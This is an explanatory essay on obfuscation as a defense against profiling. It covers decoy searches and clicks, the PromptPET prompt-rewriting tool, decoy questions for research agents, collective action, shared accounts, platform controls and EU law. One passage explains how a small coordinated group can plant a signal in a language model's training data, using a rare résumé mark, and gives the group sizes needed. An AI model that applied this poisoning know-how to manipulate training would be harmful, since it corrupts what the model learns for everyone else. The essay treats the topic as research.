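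Filters can also remove accurate data. Some of the methods that Hawat and colleagues review would treat sudden low ratings from a generous rater as noise, but the rater may have changed their mind rather than been careless. Hawat and colleagues try to protect surprising but welcome choices, which they call serendipity. Still, a company that filters aggressively against obfuscation could treat people as more regular than they are.

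Language models could make false data both more convincing and easier to detect. TrackMeNot sent fragments of news, but a program can now invent searches that suit a plausible person. Peddinti and Saxena needed only simple word-based classifiers to distinguish TrackMeNot's searches from real ones. A language model that can match a pseudonymous account to a real name from scattered details might also detect which set of searches fits a person's life.

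*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) tests decoys on research agents, which are AI systems that visit many websites to answer a question. Anyone who can monitor the connection, such as an internet provider, may be able to guess the question from the list of sites. The researchers had the agent invent decoy questions on the same subject that had a different purpose or suggested a different kind of person. The agent researched the real question and the decoys at the same time, then returned only the real answer. Decoys consistently made the guesses less accurate. Five decoys did better than three on all six reported measures, by 2 to 17 percent, but the observer could still infer a good deal. If a question requires visiting a site that reveals the subject, the researchers recommend hiding the connection with a virtual private network (VPN) or background queries.

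### Disguising what one tells an assistant

Obfuscation is harder with an assistant, because the assistant often can't help without the information a person may want to hide. *PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of someone who states their age as 35, mentions a recent diagnosis of depression and asks for a good therapist near Mountain View. Even with the age, town and diagnosis removed, the prompt would still show that the person is looking for a therapist.

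Their program, PromptPET, runs on the user's own computer and changes a message before the assistant's provider receives it. For each sensitive detail, it can do one of four things:

| Method | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Remove the detail | "35 years old" disappears |
| Make it more general | "depression" becomes "health" |
| Replace it | "Mountain View" becomes "Palo Alto" |
| Add a decoy | The message also asks for a dentist |

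When a prompt includes a decoy question, such as one about dentists, the assistant answers it separately from the real question, and PromptPET deletes the decoy's answer. PromptPET correctly recovered the real answer in 97.6 percent of cases.

Yang and Iqbal tested these methods on 2,182 real messages to chatbots. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both to answer the messages and to infer interests and demographic facts from them, as an advertiser might. The test treats the assistant's provider as a mild adversary that answers honestly but also profiles its users.

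Removing only names and similar identifiers was not enough, since the profiler could still assign an average of 1.93 labels per message. Removing more details made the answers worse. Yang and Iqbal scored how much of the original answer's content survived, and the score fell by 9 percentage points when they deleted the details least important to the question, compared with 34 when they deleted the same number of the most important ones. Decoys leave the real question intact, and they achieved 45.3 percent more privacy than removing or generalizing details.

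PromptPET then chooses a method for each detail using rules that a language model refined through trial and error. These rules outperformed handwritten rules and earlier tools, and matched the best result from any single method.

These results cover one message at a time. Yang and Iqbal explicitly exclude a provider that compares messages over weeks. Such a comparison can expose the real subject, just as repeated reports can expose the true answer, because PromptPET picks the subject of each decoy at random. If a person asks about therapy on five evenings, the decoys might concern a dentist, a sports car, a cruise, a puppy and a mortgage, and only therapy would appear five times. Keeping the same decoys every time would be safer, for the same reason that the phone should repeat its first answer.

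Replacing details can also spoil the answer. Someone in Mountain View who asks for a therapist in Palo Alto may still find one close enough, but someone who changes one of the names when asking whether two medicines are safe together could get a dangerous answer. Decoys avoid this problem in a single exchange, but an assistant with a memory may store them. It could then recommend dentists for months, or give advice based on a mix of real and invented details. Marta might get worse advice about baking at night if her assistant had also stored a decoy about working night shifts.

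PromptPET needs a fairly capable language model on the user's own machine. Yang and Iqbal used one that takes up about 9 gigabytes of graphics card memory. A person with a computer that can run this model could ask it simple questions directly, without sending them to anyone.

### Hiding, blurring and changing what one sees

Obfuscation is a poor way to hide one particular fact. The decoys that TrackMeNot and PromptPET add leave the true item in the record, so they can at most create doubt, and a company can often profit from acting on a doubtful guess. Suppose an ad for baby clothes costs 1 cent to show and earns an average of 5 cents from an expectant parent and nothing from anyone else. The company profits on average by showing the ad to anyone with more than a 20 percent chance of expecting a child. If false searches reduce its confidence that a woman is expecting from 90 percent to 50,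 she will still see the ad.

The better way to protect a secret is not to send it, or to send it in a way that no one can link to the person. Peddinti and Saxena note that TrackMeNot can't disguise a name typed into a search box, or stop a search engine from recognizing someone by their internet address. Its developers recommend adding Tor, a network that hides the address. False searches can also draw suspicion, because a random phrase about drugs or bombs may look worse than anything the person really searched for. Users can reduce this risk by choosing which news feeds supply the phrases.

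Blurring a profile is more realistic than preventing one. Harpo, an obfuscation tool, did this fairly well against a commercial profiler and added about a fifth of a second to each page's loading time. Blurring works best when the tracker has no earlier record of the person and doesn't check for false data. Schneier concedes that obfuscation "might be enough" against broad corporate surveillance for profit. A company that tracks millions of people may not find it worthwhile to remove false data from the records of a few thousand, but an intelligence agency interested in one person would.

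Defenders of obfuscation add that a tool need not work forever. If a tracker takes a year to learn to filter out false visits, the user has had a year of cover, just as the bomber crews had a few minutes of cover from radar. The bombers' cover could not be undone afterward, but companies store data, so a tracker that develops a better filter next year can apply it to this year's records. Old profiles lose some of their value as people change, but they still reveal the habits that last.

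Yang and Iqbal make a different argument that is less vulnerable to this objection. A provider can profile people as a side effect of serving them, but to defeat obfuscation it would have to build software specifically to do so, which would be much harder to explain to a court or regulator. Even where obfuscation doesn't prevent profiling, it might therefore protect people by making profiling deliberate, provided that laws punish deliberate profiling.

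False data can change what a person sees, though not always in a useful way. Harpo changed what advertisers would pay to reach people, and random clicks can change a feed. But a person who wants to stop seeing gambling ads gains little if other targeted ads replace them. Blocking trackers is simpler because the person doesn't have to fool anyone. Balebako, Leon and colleagues tested six privacy tools in November 2011 for *Measuring the Effectiveness of Privacy Tools for Limiting Behavioral Advertising*. They had automated browsers visit pages on subjects such as weddings and pregnancy, then recorded which of Google's text ads appeared on news sites. Tools that blocked trackers limited the targeted ads, and so did the industry's own opt-out cookies. Do Not Track, a browser setting that only sent companies a request not to track, had no effect. The test is old and covered only one kind of ad.

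Neither method does much to prevent influence that relies on patterns shared across a population, such as an offer sent to every customer at half past eleven. In a feed that a person likes, false data mostly make the recommendations worse. The Harpo paper describes a variant trained to reduce a version of this problem by leaving chosen interests alone. It distorted those interests by an average of 0.12 labels, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary version, and distorted other interests about as much as the ordinary version did.

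Howe and Nissenbaum also intend AdNauseam as a protest. They argue that the advertising industry takes ordinary ad blocking as a complaint about ugly or annoying ads, while false clicks object directly to surveillance. They also hope to make the data less valuable for everyone, which would take many users and raises ethical questions. The protest can succeed without protecting anyone's profile, but it conflicts with the other goals because companies have to notice the false clicks to know that anyone objects. Having AdNauseam click on every ad therefore suits a user who wants to be noticed better than one who wants the false clicks to pass for real, which requires clicking on only a few.

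## Do collective action, user settings and law protect people better?

One person's false clicks barely affect software that learns from millions of people. But if many people change their data in the same way, they can change what the software learns about everybody. Computer scientists call this *algorithmic collective action*.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how many people it takes. In their model, a share α of a platform's users follow a common plan for changing their data, and the platform trains its software on the mixture

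P = αP* + (1 − α)P0

where P* is the data the group produces and P0 is the data people would ordinarily produce. The easiest goal is to *plant a signal*, which means teaching the software to link some rare mark to a result the group wants. For example, freelancers on a job site could put an unusual dash in their résumés and label themselves web developers, so that the software learns to label anyone with the dash a web developer. If the software fits its data perfectly, the plan will work for at least a share S of the people who use the mark, where

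S = 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is how common the mark is in ordinary data, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly that data favors a different label. Suppose Δ is 1, the worst case. If one résumé in 10,000 already has the dash, a group of 0.1 percent of users can count on success for 90 percent of people. If one in 100 has it, the group needs about 9 percent of users for the same success rate. The group can be small because it only has to outnumber the other people with the dash.

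Hardt and colleagues tested collective action on nearly 30,000 real résumés by repeatedly training a language model to label freelancers' skills. A group that could change both the text and the labels controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When the group could change only the text, it needed about 10 percent of the résumés in the target category and still couldn't reliably make that category the model's first choice.

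Protection from profiling is closer to a harder goal, *erasing a signal*, in which the group tries to make the software ignore a feature such as age. Members respond as most people would if nobody knew the feature. If knowing the feature changes the probability of a response by τ on average, the guarantee is

S = 1 − 2 × ((1 − α)/α) × τ

To be sure of 90 percent success, a group needs two-thirds of all users when τ is 10 percentage points and 17 percent when τ is one point. The formula gives the size that guarantees this success rate, so a smaller group might also achieve it. But features that predict behavior well are probably much harder to erase than a rare mark is to plant.

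Erasing also requires statistics about other users, which members would have to estimate by pooling their data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that real groups can't carry out several of the strategies Hardt and colleagues studied, but also finds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. Real movements tend to split into separate groups. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to groups that know only part of each other's plans.

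People may also leave the work to others. If taking part costs c, and outsiders get a share γ of the benefit anyway, Hardt and colleagues show that joining makes sense only when

S > c / (1 − γ)

Suppose the burden of joining a collective action equals 30 percent of the benefit a member would get from full success, and outsiders get half of whatever members get. A self-interested person would then join only if success exceeded 60 percent. If outsiders get 80 percent of the benefit, no level of success is enough. The problem is especially serious for groups trying to erase a signal such as age, because software that stops using age stops using it for everyone. A group that plants a secret mark can keep most of the benefit for its members.

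### Helping other people's feeds

Some users already coordinate to change what a recommender shows other people. On TikTok, readers have organized to interact more with books by marginalized authors, whom they believed the recommender was suppressing. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) uses game theory to study when this works.

Their recommender has limited data, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in users' ratings. Suppose 100 readers each give a popular book a rating of 1, and four other readers each give a 1 to a niche book and like nothing else. In the model, these patterns have strengths of √100 = 10 and √4 = 2. If the recommender ignores patterns weaker than 3, it will recommend the popular book to all 104 people. Now suppose nine fans of the popular book also rate the niche book 0.8. The strength of the second pattern rises to about 3.03, so the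 recommender keeps it and the four readers get their book. The nine still get the popular book, because they rated it higher.

Fedorova and colleagues also ran a simulation with reading records from the website Goodreads. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it after adding niche books to the records of 80 percent of the users who liked the most popular books. The original model recommended Allan Stratton's book to 10 percent of the test readers who wanted it, and the retrained model recommended it to all of them. The share of readers who got at least one right recommendation fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points. However, only 10 to 26 test readers wanted each niche author, and few real movements could recruit as many as 80 percent of the users they target.

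*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that coordinated changes to music playlists can make lesser-known artists more visible while largely preserving other users' recommendations.

Such campaigns improve recommendations without making anyone less legible. The platform learns more about the minority and gains engagement from the majority, who click on things they would otherwise have ignored. Fedorova and colleagues show that, under common assumptions about platforms' goals, the protest benefits the platform.

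They also surveyed 100 users of recommender systems. Of these, 68 had deliberately interacted with something to influence their own recommendations, and 32 had interacted with or avoided something to influence other people's. Most who promoted something wanted to support creators they liked, and some who avoided something wanted to stop harmful content from spreading. The sample is small, but it suggests that people think about other users' feeds.

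### Sharing an account

A group of teenagers from Maryland tried to confuse Instagram by logging in to each other's accounts. According to Tom's Guide (2020), Samantha Mosley and her friends managed about 100 accounts this way. Members shared each of their accounts with a different handful of people, and a few managers regularly changed who had access to which. The false signals came from real people using the app, so they are probably harder to filter out than a program's random clicks.

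The method required a lot of trust, since anyone with access to an account could lock its owner out. Members also could not use two-factor authentication, which protects an account if someone steals the password. The group vetted newcomers and expelled people who repeatedly misbehaved.

The teenagers concluded that sharing accounts worked because Instagram's suggestions changed depending on who had used an account last. But the changes could also mean that Instagram was adjusting quickly to each person, as a good model of Marta and her brother would.

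Two small trials leave the question open. For Slate's *What Happened When Three Friends Shared One Instagram Account* (2020), a writer and two colleagues shared an account for a week. Its list of advertising interests grew to include clairvoyance and the rapper Pitbull. The writer enjoyed the variety but did not feel that they had really confused Instagram, which now had data from three phones instead of one. When the writer kept using the account the following week, the suggestions narrowed again to dogs and *The Bachelor*.

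In *Let's Be Disinterested Together* (Read, Isaak and colleagues, 2022), seven people ran one Instagram account for three weeks as an invented designer called Art Smith. Instagram assigned the account 145 topics and 319 advertising categories, from SUVs to human spaceflight. The study had no ordinary account for comparison, so we can't tell whether this was unusual. The account still gave the impression of someone educated and politically liberal, like the group. People who share accounts with similar friends may hide who did what while revealing what they have in common.

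### When free anonymity backfires

Shoppers have also swapped loyalty cards to stop stores from tracking their purchases. In *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?*, Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman use a model of a single seller and repeat customers to show that this can help each shopper but leave shoppers as a group worse off.

Suppose 100 customers each want one bag of coffee a month for two months. The most they would pay for a bag is spread evenly from $0 to $10, and the coffee costs the shop nothing. If the shop can't recognize anyone, it earns the most by charging $5 in both months, and 50 people buy each time.

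Now suppose the shop recognizes past buyers. Anyone who buys in the first month shows that they value coffee highly, so the shop will charge them more in the second month and offer a discount to those who waited. Customers who foresee this will buy in the first month only if the price is low. The shop earns the most by charging $3 in the first month, which attracts the 40 people who value a bag at $6 or more. In the second month it charges them $6 and everyone else $3. A customer who values a bag at exactly $6 gains $3 whether they buy in the first month or wait for the discount.

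| | Shop recognizes nobody | Shop recognizes past buyers |
|---|---|---|
| First-month price | $5 | $3 |
| Second-month price | $5 | $6 for past buyers, $3 for others |
| Shop's total takings | $500 | $450 |
| Customers' total gain | $250 | $325 |

Each past buyer would still prefer to hide, because passing as a new customer saves $3 in the second month. If hiding is free, they all do it. The shop then has no reason to discount for new customers, so it goes back to charging everyone $5. *Who Benefits from Online Privacy?* (Taylor and Wagman, 2008), an early version of the research, found that all consumers are better off when opting out of recognition costs something. The published version, *Hide and Seek*, adds that raising the cost helps consumers only up to a point.

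This result holds only if customers think ahead. If they bought whenever the price was below what the coffee was worth to them, a shop that recognized them would charge about $5.71 in the first month. In the second month, it would charge past buyers the same price and everyone else $2.86. It would take in $571 and leave customers a total gain of only $224, so free anonymity would help them. Real shoppers probably think ahead somewhat. The model also leaves out competitors, which real shoppers can often turn to.

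### Is mass obfuscation fair?

Brunton and Nissenbaum's book on obfuscation also considers ethical objections to it, including that it is dishonest because a false search is meant to mislead. Defenders can reply that people do not owe the truth to a company that collects their data without giving them a real choice. This reply is fairly convincing for a hidden tracker, but less so when false data affect other people, for example by distorting a rating that shoppers rely on. Coordinated playlist changes avoid much of the problem because participants use songs and playlists they really have. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* stresses this authenticity and contrasts it with malicious attacks.

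False activity also uses electricity and bandwidth. Trackers and ads use them too, so a tool that blocks trackers may save more than its false clicks waste. This waste is a stronger objection to AI decoys, because a research agent that investigates five false questions alongside a real one does roughly six times the work.

People who obfuscate their data can seem to be free riding on a service funded by other people's data. They can answer that they never agreed to exchange their data for the service and would accept ads that don't depend on tracking. That answer works only if the service could survive on such ads or on subscriptions. If it couldn't, people could keep obfuscating only as long as most users didn't.

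The objection that false clicks hurt small businesses is harder to answer. If a small shop pays 50 cents a click and has a daily budget of $20, 40 false clicks use up the whole budget. A small publisher may at first earn money from false clicks on its pages, but an advertising network that suspects fraud could withhold the money or close the publisher's account. AdNauseam's exemption for sites that don't track people may not help, because a small business that depends on a large advertising network may have little say in how the network tracks people. False searches and page visits cause less of this harm, so people who mainly want to blur their profiles have good reason to prefer them to false clicks.

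### Buttons and built-in randomness

A platform's own controls avoid most of these objections, if they work. In 2022, Mozilla published an audit of YouTube's controls based on data from more than 20,000 volunteers. The "Not interested" button prevented only 11 percent of unwanted recommendations, "Dislike" 12 percent, removing a video from the watch history 29 percent, and "Don't recommend channel" 43 percent.

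In a later study, Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick got much better results with automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one subject and then tried to stop YouTube from recommending more. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88 percent of the recommendations on that subject from the home page but had little effect on those beside a video. Both studies could be right, since the automated accounts kept pressing the button and most people don't. Liu and colleagues also surveyed adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44 percent did not know the button existed.

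A small, informal test suggests that automatic settings can fail too, even when they are switched on. The Star Tribune describes a high school senior who created an Instagram account for an invented 16-year-old boy. Instagram should have filtered out sensitive content for that account by default, but over two weeks it recommended at least 28 videos describing sexual acts. Four other young testers also received sexual content.

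Platforms could also add randomness themselves, so that users would not have to click on things they dislike. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* with 200 simulated users whose choices came from a language model. In one run, the users looked for unfamiliar films or books, and in a second they relied on the recommender. The researchers divided the number of categories the recommender showed in the first run by the number it showed in the second. A higher ratio means a user's own effort makes more difference.

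Mildly random recommendations did not help users escape. This may partly reflect the measure, which divides the number of categories explorers see by the number passive users see. If explorers see 12 and passive users see 8, the ratio is 1.5. Adding two random categories to both feeds lowers it to 1.4 (14 to 10), even though everyone sees more variety. Randomness can broaden a feed without giving users more control over it. Like any exploration, it also gives the company useful data.

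### A feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Users must be able to switch easily, and the design must not manipulate them into a different choice. Meta offered such a feed on Facebook and Instagram, but the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever a user closed them or moved to another section.

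According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organizations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Bits of Freedom then sued Meta in Amsterdam. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the District Court ruled in October 2025 that making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy. It ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to find.

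Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them for most users on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling. In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the order. The penalty for breaking it was €100,000 a day, and the court raised the maximum from €5 million to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. By then Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, but it planned to contest the finding in separate proceedings.

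Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether Meta complied, which was harder because Meta was showing different users different versions of its apps. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026), the group concluded that Meta now appeared to follow all the orders. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, Dutch users may lose the lasting choice. The order does not give people elsewhere in the EU that choice.

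Fabbri notes that the European Commission has not issued detailed guidance on these controls, and asks whether people will use them. The three Chinese users who switched personalization off and then back on give reason to doubt that people will. But when a feed keeps resetting, we can't tell how many people would stay with the alternative.

Courts could also reward platforms for giving users control. Hof (2026) reports in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* that a German court named Mastodon and Bluesky as examples of social networks that could keep their legal protection as hosts of other people's posts. Hof thinks the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds but finds its reasoning about user control promising. If other courts adopt that reasoning, platforms would have a financial reason to give users more control.

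The same EU law bans platforms from targeting ads by profiling minors or by using sensitive data such as health. The EU's data protection law also lets anyone object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. People who know about this right and use it could protect themselves from targeted offers much better than they could by giving false data.

### Rules on manipulation and prices

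Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Since August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

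The bans can apply to a system that merely has a distorting effect, so a company can't necessarily escape them by arguing that its software learned the tactic without anyone planning it. They also don't require the system to use personal data. But they would probably not cover the $80 subscription offered to a tired woman at half past eleven, because tiredness isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities and a court might not consider $80 significant harm. The case would be stronger against a system that drove a problem gambler into debt, though it might still be hard to show how much of the gambling the system caused.

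The rules on addictive design may reach more ordinary features. In July 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram, after a similar one against TikTok. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that the Commission was particularly concerned about children and vulnerable adults. The preliminary finding does not require any change, but a final decision could force Meta to change features such as endless scrolling, which need no personal data.

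Rules on personalized prices mostly require disclosure. Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making to personalize a price. A similar New York State law, enforced since November 2025, requires a notice next to any price that an algorithm set using the customer's personal data. Neither law limits the price itself, and the FTC's August 2026 proposal also concerned undisclosed use of data.

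A notice does little for people who don't read it, but it could be valuable in the coffee example. Customers who expected a higher price next month gained $325, compared with $224 for those who didn't. If a notice led people to hold out for a discount, it might help them more than hiding would.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it can block | Who bears the cost | Does it reach influence that needs no personal data? |
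|---|---|---|---|
| False data from one person | Accurate profiling of that person | The user, and advertisers if the tool clicks on ads | No |
| Coordinated data changes | Patterns the software learns from everyone | Participants | Partly |
| Shared accounts | Linking a record to one person | Members, who must trust each other | No |
| Anonymous shopping | Prices based on past purchases | The shopper, and possibly other shoppers | No |
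| Feedback buttons | Some unwanted recommendations | The user, who has to keep pressing | Partly |
| Randomness added by the platform | Some repetition in the feed | Users, who get less relevant items | No |
| Feed without profiling | Ranking based on a personal profile | The platform, and users who miss relevant posts | No |
| Disclosure of personalized prices | Secret use of personal data in pricing | Sellers | No |
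| AI Act bans | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | AI companies and regulators | Yes |
| Rules on addictive design | Features that encourage compulsive use | Platforms and regulators | Yes |

Collective action can partly protect people because companies learn even the most common habits from behavior, which people can agree to change. Suppose 6 percent of customers accept an offer at 11:30 p.m. and 5 percent accept it at noon. If a fifth of customers agreed to refuse every late offer, the late rate would fall to about 4.8 percent. A company that sends everyone the offer at the same time would then earn more by moving it to noon, which would also protect tired people who had never joined the boycott. But a company that keeps individual records could identify the people who always refuse, send them the offer at noon and keep sending it to everyone else at night. The boycott would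 therefore work better if the law also limited profiling.
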